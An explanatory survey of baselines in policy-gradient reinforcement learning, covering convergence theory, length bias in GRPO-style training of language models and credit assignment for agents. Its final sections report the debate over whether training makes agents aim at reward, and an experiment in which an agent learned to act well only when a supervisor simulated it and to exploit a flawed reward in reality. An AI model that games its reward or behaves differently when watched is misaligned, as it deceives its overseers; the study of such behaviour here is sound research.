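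The results were less clear with ordinary policy gradient. Raising or lowering the baseline by equal amounts made little difference, possibly because the shifts were badly scaled to the action values. When the researchers scaled the shifts to the advantages in each state, the higher baseline again kept the policy's entropy higher, but this time it reduced returns. The experiments therefore support a link between higher baselines and more varied behaviour more strongly than a general rule that higher baselines produce better policies.

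### Aggressive updates and the committal rate

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* explains why the value function works where variance reduction cannot be the reason. For natural policy gradient, the mean squared size of an update at a step size of 1 is

Σ (r(a) − b)² / π(a)

In the three-armed example, with probabilities of 1%, 98% and 1%, this is about 100 without a baseline and 58 with the value function as the baseline. At 0.1%, 99.8% and 0.1%, it is about 1,000 and 580. Both figures grow without limit as the policy becomes more deterministic, yet the method without a baseline can fail permanently, while the method with the value function converges to the best arm.

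The difference lies in how fast the policy becomes certain when it keeps drawing the same action. Suppose a program draws action a on every step, and let π_t(a) be its probability after t steps. The committal rate is the largest exponent κ for which

t^κ × (1 − π_t(a))

stays bounded as t grows. If the chance of doing anything else shrinks like 1/t, the rate is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

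A rate of 1 is the dividing line. Suppose the chance of trying another action on step t is 1/(t + 1). The chance of having tried nothing else after n steps is then

1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

which falls to zero, so the program is certain to try something else eventually. If the chance on step t is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the corresponding product never falls below one half, and the program may repeat its first action for ever.

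Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate when rewards are positive. Each pull adds a roughly constant amount to the action's score, so the probability of choosing any other action shrinks exponentially as the pulls repeat. With the value function as the baseline, the rate is 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action's reward can exceed the policy's average reward by at most 1 − π(a), so the updates that favour a dominant action shrink as its probability approaches 1. Once the policy samples better actions again, its average reward can rise above the dominant action's reward, and each further pull of the dominant action then makes that action less likely.

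The proof of convergence assumes that the baseline is the true value function rather than an estimate, and that one action is strictly better than all others. Any constant step size works with fixed rewards, but with noisy rewards the step size depends on the true average rewards, which are unknown in practice. The version for tasks with many states also requires exact action values and a starting distribution that covers every state. The committal-rate analysis covers only fixed rewards.

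Under these assumptions, the expected shortfall from the best reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the constant can be very large. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action was worth about 0.97 and the second best 0.95. The policy initially chose the second-best action 88% of the time and took about 8 million updates to move away from it.

### Ordinary policy gradient escapes, but perhaps slowly

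Ordinary policy gradient is less prone to permanent failure because it multiplies the update for a pulled arm by 1 − π(a). In the two-armed example with a baseline of −1, it still has a 9% chance of pulling the right arm next after ten wrong pulls in a row, compared with 1 in 73,000 under natural policy gradient.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that ordinary policy gradient can reach the best action with a small constant step size and no variance reduction. *Small steps no more* (2025) showed that, with a softmax policy and no baseline, policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, provided no two actions have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended the result, under further conditions, to policies that compute their scores from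 features of the actions.

These theorems do not bound how long a program may first spend on a poor action. Researchers measure the resulting loss as regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Lattimore (2026) proved in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* that regret grows slowly, at a polylogarithmic rate, if the step size is small enough. But for ten actions, a million steps, and gaps of 0.1 to 1 between the best reward and the others, the theorem requires a step size of about 0.000005.

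The theorem's limit on the step size may be stricter than necessary, but some limit is needed. Lattimore's *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a continuous-time version of the problem. In one example, one action is excellent, a second is nearly as good and many others are worthless. If the step size is too large relative to the square of the gap between the top two actions, regret can grow in proportion to time even over long runs.

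*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) allows larger steps in continuous time, but its guarantee can take extremely long to become useful. For ten arms with mean rewards of 1, 0.9 and eight zeros, and a noise variance of 1, the bound on regret at half the permitted step size is about 4 × 10¹⁴. This is more than the program could lose in its first 10¹⁴ units of time. The learning rule includes a baseline, but the baseline drops out of the equation for the policy's path because random noise is much larger than the reward over very short intervals. The level of a baseline therefore matters most when a single reward, minus the baseline, can noticeably change the policy.

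### Several equally good answers

A baseline can also affect which of several equally good actions the policy keeps. Suppose a language model gives one of two correct answers to a question, each half the time, and both earn a reward of 1. The average update is zero at any baseline, since neither answer is better. But with ordinary policy gradient, a baseline of 0 and a step size of 1, the probability of whichever answer the model gives first rises from 50% to 62%. Further samples can push the model far towards one answer by chance. With a baseline of 1, the probabilities don't change. With a baseline of 2, the probability of the answer just given falls to 38%, which encourages the model to alternate.

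With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 makes the policy drift randomly between correct answers, while a baseline of 1 does not. A group baseline prevents this drift when every answer in the group is correct. In a mixed group, however, a correct answer that happens to be sampled three times is reinforced three times as much as one sampled once.

An unbiased baseline cannot prevent every loss of variety, because part of the loss comes from the average update, which the baseline does not change. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Its average reward is 0.8. The average update raises the score of the first answer by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and that of the second by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the more common answer extends its lead although it is no better. A designer who wants to keep both answers has to change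 the objective, for instance by adding a diversity reward or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Subtracting the value of the chosen action

Even if the best action is only slightly better than the rest, a program that maximises expected return eventually learns to choose it almost every time. One proposal to limit this replaces the value of the state in the advantage with the learned value of the action taken:

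r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

This weight shrinks to zero as Q becomes accurate, so each action receives only a limited amount of reinforcement.

Suppose the delivery robot's returns, 1.8 for continuing and 1 for stopping, are immediate rewards. Each action's Q starts at zero and changes to the latest reward after each trial of that action, and the program adds each weight to the chosen action's score. The score for continuing rises by 1.8 the first time the robot continues, the score for stopping rises by 1 the first time it stops, and neither changes afterwards. If the scores began equal, the softmax function gives continuing a probability of 69% once the robot has tried both actions.

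The proposal's supporters argue that the usual advantage can reinforce one action without limit. If the estimate of V jumps to the latest reward, it alternates between 1.8 and 1. Continuing then gains 0.8 each time the robot continues after stopping, and stopping loses 0.8 each time it stops after continuing. Critics reply that the definition of the advantage is sound and that the estimate jumps because V is learned too fast. An accurate V would also lead the robot to continue almost every time, because that maximises its return. The critics blame a premature loss of variety on poor exploration. The supporters do not regard the highest return as the goal, because they see reward as a way to shape behaviour by a limited amount.

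The new rule uses an action-dependent baseline without the correction term, so its average update no longer follows the gradient of expected return. The resulting policy continues with probability 69% and earns 1.55 on average, whereas always continuing would earn 1.8. The result also depends on how fast Q learns. If Q moves only halfway towards each reward, the total reinforcement doubles to 3.6 for continuing and 2 for the other action, and the probability of continuing rises to 83%. A penalty for moving away from an even starting policy can produce the same 69% probability, but the designer sets the penalty's strength directly.

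In a small experiment, a transformer played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Alternating between cooperation and defection gave the highest reward, and PPO quickly learned to alternate almost all the time. With the action-conditioned rule, the average probability of alternating over ten trials rose above 90%, then fell to about 70% after 10,000 rounds of training. The policy kept some variety, as intended, but results differed between trials and the policy may have been drifting towards random play. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a large language model would reach the predicted probabilities.

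### Fresh data and old data

A higher baseline can protect a program that learns from fresh data because the policy's own choices limit the negative updates. While the program draws a poor action often, it also lowers that action's probability often. As the action becomes rare, so do these updates. Old data do not provide this feedback because the recorded actions stay the same however much the policy changes.

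For example, suppose the right arm gives a reward of 1, the wrong arm gives 0, and the current policy picks the right arm only 5% of the time. The old data come from a policy that picked each arm half the time. The table gives the average change in θ under ordinary policy gradient at a step size of 1, without importance weights.

| Baseline | Fresh data | Old data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.048 | +0.475 |
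| 1 | +0.048 | +0.025 |
| 2 | +0.048 | −0.425 |

With old data and a baseline of 0, the program learns from recorded successes that the current policy would rarely produce. A baseline of 2 gives both arms negative weights. Because the correct arm is far more common in the data than in the current policy, it then loses more than it gains. As the policy approaches certainty on the wrong arm, the average change approaches −0.5 rather than zero.

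This is consistent with language-model experiments by Arnal and colleagues, in which accuracy and variety both collapsed when the baseline was at or above the average reward of old answers. These results do not contradict the finding that higher baselines preserve entropy on fresh data, because the baseline in those experiments also changed the average update.

Data collected by a deliberately more varied policy can keep a program from getting stuck on a worse action. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient with exact importance weights converges to the best action for any bounded baseline if the data-collecting policy keeps trying every action. The smallest action probability may shrink over time, but it must do so more slowly than 1/√t. In the two-armed example, a program that picked an arm at random on one pull in ten would try the better arm at least 5% of the time, so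 it could not pull the worse arm forever.

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) also finds a benefit in a simpler setting, where a softmax policy learns from reward-weighted samples. Data from another policy can speed up convergence under certain conditions. Whether old data help therefore depends on which actions they contain, and on whether the baseline and importance weights suit the policy that produced the data.

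## Choosing the baseline when an action is a token, an answer or a turn

An analyst can describe one run of a language model as hundreds of token actions, a few turns or a single long answer. This choice determines which baselines leave the average update unchanged. A baseline may depend on anything that came before the action, but not on any part of the action or anything that followed from it.

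Suppose a coding assistant fixes a bug in three turns of 300 tokens each and runs the program's tests after the first and second turns.

| Unit of action | Actions in the run | What the baseline may use |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 900 | The prompt, earlier tokens and earlier test results |
| Turn | 3 | The prompt, earlier turns and earlier test results |
| Whole answer | 1 | The prompt only |

In all three cases the baseline may also use other runs on the same prompt.

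The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its direction factor is a sum:

∇ log π(answer) = Σ ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

If a run has one reward at the end and one baseline throughout, the update is exactly the same whether the action is a token, an answer or a turn. The updates differ only when the baseline changes during the run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the usual proof that the baseline term cancels in expectation holds when each token is an action and the text so far is the state.

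An error arises if a program calculates the baseline for one unit and applies it to a larger one. Suppose the assistant starts by either running the tests or editing the code, each half the time, and succeeds in 90% of runs that start with tests and 20% of those that start with edits. After the first turn, a critic forecasts success rates of 1 and 0. These forecasts are a valid baseline for the second turn, even though they are inaccurate. But if the program also subtracts them from the weight on the first turn, the average weight is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for testing and 0.2 − 0 = +0.2 for editing. The average change in the log-odds of testing first is then

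0.25 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −0.075

instead of 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.2) = +0.175, and the assistant learns to skip the tests.

### Actions that last several steps

An option is an action that can last several steps. It consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. A language model's turn is an option whose steps are tokens. A semi-Markov decision process allows the time between decisions to vary, so it can describe an agent that chooses between options.

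If an option lasts k steps and ends in state s′, its return is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(s′)

Adding c to the reward on every step adds c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) while the option runs, as in an episode of k steps. A longer option collects more of the constant. In a continuing task, however, V(s′) also rises by c/(1 − γ), and the total increase is

c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

The length k has dropped out, so the constant does not favour long or short options.

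This is no longer true if the designer adds c once per decision. An agent that always chooses options of k steps then collects

c(1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + …) = c/(1 − γᵏ)

At γ = 0.9, a constant c added to the reward at every decision adds a total of 10c to the discounted return with one-step options, 2.44c with five-step options and 1.54c with ten-step options. A bonus per decision therefore favours short options, and a penalty favours long ones.

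Suppose the delivery robot works forever and chooses between one-step trips that earn 1 per step and five-step trips that earn 1.2 per step. Always making short trips is worth 10 and always making long trips is worth 12. If the designer adds c to the reward on every step, both values rise by 10c and long trips stay better. If the designer instead adds c once per trip, the values become 10 + 10c and 12 + 2.44c, so short trips become better once c exceeds about 0.26.

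A program that centres rewards has to subtract the average reward on every step of an option, instead of once per option. The baseline in the policy update, however, must not depend on how long the option lasts, because the agent's choice of option affects that duration.

Language-model training rarely uses discounting. Lambert explains that designers set γ to 1 because the reward is given for the whole answer, though he expects that discounting may matter again for agents that take many separate actions. Without discounting, the offset for k steps is kc. A penalty of 0.01 per turn then subtracts 0.03 from the coding assistant's return if it writes its 900 tokens in three turns, but only 0.01 if it writes them all in one, which gives it an incentive to test its work less often. A penalty of 0.0001 per token subtracts 0.09 in either case, which removes that incentive but encourages the assistant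 to write less.

### Weighting the baseline by answer length

When the action is a whole answer, the group baseline combines the rewards of answers with different lengths. The baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate weights each reward by the squared norm of the answer's gradient, which takes a lot of computation. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OPO, which weights by the number of tokens instead. The method assumes that token gradients have similar norms and are roughly at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared norm of their sum then grows in proportion to ℓ, the number of tokens. If the token gradients all pointed the same way, it would grow in proportion to ℓ².

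A more general baseline covers both cases by weighting each reward by ℓ to the power α:

b = Σ ℓᵅr / Σ ℓᵅ

For example, a group might contain a right answer of 100 tokens with a reward of 1 and a wrong answer of 400 tokens with a reward of 0.

| α | Calculation | Baseline | Weight of the right answer | Weight of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 100/500 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
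| 2 | 10,000/170,000 | 0.059 | +0.941 | −0.059 |

The baseline falls here because the wrong answer is longer. If the lengths were swapped, α = 1 would give a baseline of 0.8. When wrong answers are usually longer, length weighting resembles the lowered baseline that Arnal and colleagues tested on old data. On old data, length weighting would change the average update as well as the variance.

The experimental evidence for length weighting is thin. Hao and colleagues compared OPO with GRPO on fresh data, with eight answers per prompt. With one attempt per problem, OPO scored 95.3% on the MATH-500 benchmark and GRPO scored 95.1%. Their respective scores were 68.5% and 68.0% on the 2024 AIME competition problems, and 50.0% and 50.2% on the 2025 AIME. OPO's largest lead was 85.3% to 81.3% on the 2025 AIME with 16 attempts per problem, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about one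 problem. GRPO also divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length weighting.

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because it also tests RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. OPO beat both RLOO and GRPO on all four mathematics benchmarks, with and without a Python tool. However, the scores are each method's peak during training, so they provide little evidence of how stable the methods were.

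The same paper questions the assumption behind OPO. Li and colleagues estimated each token's squared gradient length from the model's output probabilities:

1 − 2π(chosen token) + Σ π(v)², summed over every possible token v

If there are only two possible tokens, this is 0.5 for a token chosen with a probability of 50% and 0.0002 for one chosen with 99%, so one uncertain token counts as much as 2,500 confident ones. By this estimate, answers of the same length had very different gradient sizes, and within a group the longer answers tended to have smaller gradients, whereas length weighting assumes they have larger ones.

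Their own method calculates a separate baseline for each token position and weights each reward by the estimated squared gradients up to that position. It had the highest score in all eight comparisons. With a Python tool, it reached 41.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 29.9% for OPO and 27.6% for GRPO. Using four answers per prompt instead of 32 cut generated tokens by about two thirds and worked about as well. When the researchers replaced the gradient estimate with answer length, training collapsed early. This suggests that length is a poor substitute for gradient size, though both the estimate and the tests come from one group.

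### The effect of an answer's own length

OPO's baseline also includes the length and reward of the answer it scores. Let s be the answer's share of all the tokens in its group, and b₋ the length-weighted average reward of the other answers. Then

r − b = (1 − s)(r − b₋)

If all G answers are equally long, 1 − s equals (G − 1)/G for every answer, so adjusting the step size can compensate for it. If their lengths differ, the factor varies between answers and biases the average update.

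Suppose a group consists of one right answer and one wrong answer, and the wrong answer has 400 tokens. The right answer has a weight of 0.8 if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.2 if it has 1,600. If the right answer has 400 tokens instead, the wrong answer has a weight of −0.8 if it has 100 tokens and −0.2 if it has 1,600. The baseline therefore favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, although the reward does not depend on length.

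Larger groups reduce the bias but do not remove it. If one answer in a group of eight has 8,000 tokens and the other seven have 1,000 each, the long answer keeps 47% of its leave-one-out weight and the others keep 93%. Using b₋ as the baseline avoids the bias because b₋ does not depend on the answer's own length or reward. Li and colleagues call the bias of group estimates negligible because it is inversely proportional to the group size, but they recommend groups of only four.

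### Dividing the loss by answer length

Standard GRPO introduces a similar bias in a different way. It averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, which divides the answer's weight by its length. The weight is then

(r − b)/ℓ = r/ℓ − b/ℓ

The second term is a baseline that depends on the answer, so it does not cancel on average. When wrong answers receive a reward of 0, only this term makes them less likely, and its effect is weaker for long answers.

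The table shows the effect for a policy with one adjustable score for each of three possible answers. The baseline is the average reward of 0.2. For simplicity, the example leaves out the division by the standard deviation and measures length in hundreds of tokens.

| Answer | Probability | Tokens | Weight | Average change in score | Weight divided by length | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
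| Right | 20% | 400 | +0.8 | +0.160 | +0.20 | +0.052 |
| Short and wrong | 40% | 100 | −0.2 | −0.080 | −0.20 | −0.056 |
| Long and wrong | 40% | 400 | −0.2 | −0.080 | −0.05 | +0.004 |

The division makes the long wrong answer more likely, even though it receives no reward. Without the division, both wrong answers would become less likely at the same rate.

Liu and colleagues identified this bias while studying why answers grow longer during training. Researchers had often interpreted this growth as a sign that models were learning to reason, particularly in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by length and by the standard deviation.

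They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on competition mathematics problems. With both methods, answers grew longer as rewards rose. Answers kept growing with GRPO after rewards had begun to level off, whereas the growth slowed with Dr. GRPO. On five test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers with about the same accuracy. Results were similar for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. These experiments show that part of the growth in length came from the loss function, but they do not measure the effect of either division alone because Dr. GRPO removes both.

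The problem is also older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided by answer length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect that the division came from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length.

### Later tests of the length bias

Wrong answers seem to drive the growth in length. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a fine-tuning method that used both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than a version that used only right ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) infers that harder training problems should push a model towards longer answers, because the model gets more of them wrong.

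The size of the effect is less certain. *R²PO* (2026) reports that over 100 steps of GRPO training, the average length of wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while that of correct answers stayed at 212. This fits the theory, but the test used only 100 school mathematics problems and did not include a GRPO run without the division for comparison.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because the updates from right and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that calculates one importance weight per answer. GSPO's clipping removes many more tokens from the update, and right answers dominate the remaining tokens, so the model's answers keep getting shorter. The same division can therefore lengthen or shorten answers, depending on which updates remain after clipping.

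Length bias does not explain every difference between learning from right answers and learning from wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on only right answers or only wrong ones, and found the same trends in performance after switching to Dr. GRPO's loss.

A designer who stops dividing the loss by answer length still has to scale it another way. Lambert compares three ways of scaling the loss on a batch of two answers, 4 and 7 tokens long, with the same advantage.

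| Loss divided by | Gradient per token, 4-token answer | Gradient per token, 7-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer's length | 0.250 | 0.143 |
| Total tokens in the batch | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| A fixed maximum length of 7 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

Dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch still lets an answer's length affect its own weight, though only slightly in a large batch. Dividing by a fixed constant avoids this. Lambert warns that the balance between short and long answers can reverse when gradients from several small batches are added together before each update. Engineers often choose whichever method is most numerically stable. A designer who wants shorter answers can subtract a penalty per token from the reward, which applies equally to right and wrong answers.

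### Comparing turns that start from the same state

An agent that shops online or operates software may take dozens of turns before it earns a reward. GRPO gives every turn in a run the same advantage, based on the whole run's reward, so it penalises a good search in a failed run. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which finds identical states in different runs, such as the same page of search results, and compares the returns of the turns taken from them. This needs no extra model calls because the runs already exist.

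Two turns can start on the same page after very different histories. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, argue that mixing such turns severely biases the estimated advantages. For example, suppose a shopping agent reaches the checkout page with the right item in its basket half the time and the wrong item the other half. In either case, it then buys or goes back with equal probability.

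| Item in basket | Action | Average return | Weight, same page | Weight, same page and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Buy | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Right | Go back | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | Buy | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | Go back | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The weights in the fourth column are poor estimates of the advantages. They make going back look good with the right item and bad with the wrong one. The average update is still correct as long as the agent can see which item it chose, because the history comes before the action and an error that depends only on the history cancels. For example, with the right item in the basket, the log-odds of buying change by 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.05 with page-only groups and by 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.05 with matched histories.

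The bias that He and colleagues describe is therefore an error in individual advantages, which adds variance and can skew the learning path. It biases the update if the program reuses old data without exact importance weights. Repeated visits can also bias the update, because a group includes every visit by the same run. Suppose a successful run and a failed run both reach a page. If the successful run visits it once, the group average is 1/2 and the successful action has a weight of 1/2. If that action leads the agent back to the same page, the average rises to 2/3 and the weight falls to 1/3.

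### Matching histories

Comparing only turns with identical histories gives better estimates but leaves very few turns to compare. He et al. tested agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. At least 90% of turns shared their current state with another turn. When the previous four states also had to match, the share fell to 19% in ALFWorld and 9% in WebShop. Training failed when it used only turns with fully matching histories.

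HGPO calculates one advantage for each depth of history and takes a weighted average. With a memory of two earlier steps, for instance, it forms one group from turns that share the current state, a second from turns that also share the previous state, and a third from turns that also share the state before that. It weights their advantages by 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, most of them averaged over three runs. The "state only" column shows HGPO without the groups that match earlier states.

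| Task | Earlier steps in memory | GiGPO | HGPO, state only | HGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 2 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 4 | 91.5% | 88.8% | 92.1% |
| WebShop | 2 | 66.5% | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| WebShop | 4 | 73.2% | 74.7% | 78.1% |

With the smaller model, HGPO beat GiGPO in every comparison, but on WebShop with the shorter memory it did slightly better without matching histories. With the 7-billion-parameter model, HGPO's scores ranged from 0.3 points below GiGPO's to 2.2 points above. He and colleagues suggest that the larger model gains less because it solves tasks in fewer steps. Both methods did far better than GRPO, which reached 70.1% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and 56.8% on WebShop with the smaller model. These results therefore support comparing individual turns much more strongly than they support matching histories.

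HGPO also discounts rewards once per turn, regardless of how many tokens the turn contains. At γ = 0.9, success on the third turn is worth 0.81 at the first turn, and success on the sixth is worth 0.59. This gives the agent a reason to do more in each turn, much as a penalty per turn would.

*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Liu, 2026) keeps the exact match of histories and adds another signal that also covers turns with no exact match. The method estimates from the existing runs how promising each state is, and credits a turn for moving the agent to a more promising one. The estimates combine several depths of history and give more weight to those with less variance. This uses more of the data but introduces some bias because, as with a bootstrapping critic, errors in the next state's estimated value do not cancel.

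## Actions that include reasoning, self-modification and creating other agents

An MDP has a fixed list of actions, but an agent may also make choices outside that list, such as reasoning before it acts, changing its own goals or building another agent. The proof that a baseline cancels holds for any choice the policy samples, including a step of reasoning. Other results from simpler tasks are less robust. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a continuing task, but an agent that can choose the constant has an incentive to raise it. A penalty on an agent's power may leave out the power of a second agent that the first one builds.

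### Credit for a plan

Suppose a language model either writes a plan or skips it, and then writes an answer. Let z be the choice about the plan and a the answer. The direction factor for the pair is a sum, as it is for the tokens of an answer:

∇ log π(z, a | s) = ∇ log π(z | s) + ∇ log π(a | s, z)

Writing the plan is an internal action, because it affects later behaviour without acting on the environment. The cancellation proof needs only a policy that samples z with probabilities that add up to 1, so a baseline b(s) calculated before the plan cancels in both parts. A baseline b(s, z) that depends on the plan cancels only in the second part. In the first part, it removes

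Σ b(s, z) ∇π(z | s)

from the average update. If b(s, z) is the exact success rate after each choice, this sum is the entire gradient for planning.

For example, the model might answer correctly 80% of the time when it plans and 20% of the time when it doesn't. It plans half the time and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer.

| Baseline subtracted for the planning choice | Average weight after planning | Average weight after skipping | Average change in log-odds of planning |
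|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, calculated before the choice | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.15 |
| Exact forecast after the choice (0.8 or 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaccurate forecast after the choice (0.95 or 0.15) | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

With the inaccurate forecast, the model learns to stop planning, just as the coding assistant learned to skip its tests. A program can avoid this by subtracting 0.5 from the weight on the plan's tokens and 0.8 from the weight on the tokens of the answer that follows.

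A forecast made partway through the reasoning removes part of the credit. Suppose half the plans are good and succeed 90% of the time, while the others succeed 70%. If the program fixes a baseline of 0.8 after the model decides to plan but before it writes the plan, good plans have an average weight of +0.1 and poor ones −0.1. The model learns to write better plans, but the decision to plan gets no credit.

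A group baseline can have the same effect. Suppose a program samples one plan and then eight answers that follow it, and subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each answer's reward. The resulting eight weights add up to zero. All eight multiply the same direction factor for the plan, so the plan's update is exactly zero, however well the answers do. To give the plan credit, the program has to compare it with other plans for the same prompt.

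### Computation that the policy does not sample

A language model performs a long deterministic calculation between one token and the next. The intermediate results have no probabilities of their own, so they have no direction factors and no individual baselines. The weight G − b applies to the sampled token and scales the change to every parameter that affected that token's probability.

Suppose the log-odds of planning are w₁h + w₂k, where h and k are features that the network calculates from the prompt. If the probability of planning is 0.5, an update with weight +0.3 after the agent plans changes w₁ by 0.3 × 0.5 × h and w₂ by 0.3 × 0.5 × k. If h is 1 and k is 0, w₁ rises by 0.15 and w₂ stays the same. If h and k are both 1, both parameters rise by 0.15, even if only h is a good reason to plan.

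A designer who wants to score h separately can make the network sample it, so that h becomes an internal action with a probability and can have its own baseline. Williams's 1992 analysis covered networks of such random units and allowed a separate baseline for each connection.

### The dispute over what reward reinforces

Training strengthens features that were active when a model made a successful choice, whether or not they caused the success. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, disagree about what this means for a trained agent's goals.

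Some argue that reward is a signal that changes the network, and that a trained agent need not care about reward at all. For example, a trainer might press a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and picking up rubbish. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it need not want to press it. It may even avoid the button, because rewarding itself for pressing it would make it care less about rubbish. Convergence proofs of reward-maximising behaviour usually assume that the learner keeps trying every action, but a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

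Critics reply that training also selects internal choices. When the reward and the task diverge, an agent that considers what will earn reward gets more reward than one that considers only the task, so training should favour thoughts about reward. Their opponents answer that an update can't directly strengthen a thought that never occurs, and that simple routines may already earn most of the available reward, leaving little for such thoughts to add. The critics think that a capable agent will eventually have the thought, and that the first few successes may be enough to make it a habit.

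The policy gradient shows how strong this pressure is in a simple case. Suppose aiming at reward is an internal choice with probability q, and aiming at the task is the alternative. Both earn the same in 95% of training episodes, and aiming at reward earns 1 more in the remaining 5%. The average change in the log-odds of aiming at reward is then

q(1 − q) × 0.05

This is 0.0125 if q is one half, but only 0.00005 if q is 0.001. The pressure the critics describe exists whenever q is above zero, but it starts 250 times weaker in the model that rarely has the thought. The formula doesn't give the value of q, and in a neural network, updates for other choices can also change it.

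The claim that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it is too broad, because an action with a reward of 1 becomes less likely if the baseline is 2. The claim's main proponent later withdrew the general wording and limited the argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward fits the critics' description much better. Both sides appeal to human behaviour, since some people become addicted to drugs and many avoid them for fear of addiction. This is weak evidence about artificial networks, and most of the dispute rests on arguments rather than experiments.

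### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

A supervisor may override a robot's choice, or a damaged motor may carry out a different movement. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) represents these cases with a modified-action MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with an added function, P_A(a | π, s). This function gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent has policy π. Without modification, it equals π(a | s). It can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who simulates the agent before letting it act.

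Whether a learner anticipates modifications depends on how it estimates the value of a state:

- **Q-learning** uses the value of the best next action, even if the supervisor would block it.
- **Virtual Sarsa** draws the next action from the agent's own policy. Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of a particular next action instead of the maximum.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that actually takes place.
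- **Evolution strategies** try many slightly different policies and favour those that earn the most reward in practice.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct without any modification. The proofs require a table of values and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. For virtual Sarsa, they also require a policy that eventually always picks the highest-valued action. The result extends Orseau and Armstrong's from interruptions to arbitrary modifications. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications on later steps but not on the current one. Its equations may have no solution, but it converges if one exists.

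All four algorithms were tested in a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses between a simulation and reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. The values in the last column are calculated from these rewards, without discounting.

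| Policy | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Learned by empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Learned by evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by fooling the supervisor, behaving well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because these agents make the flaw in the reward obvious.

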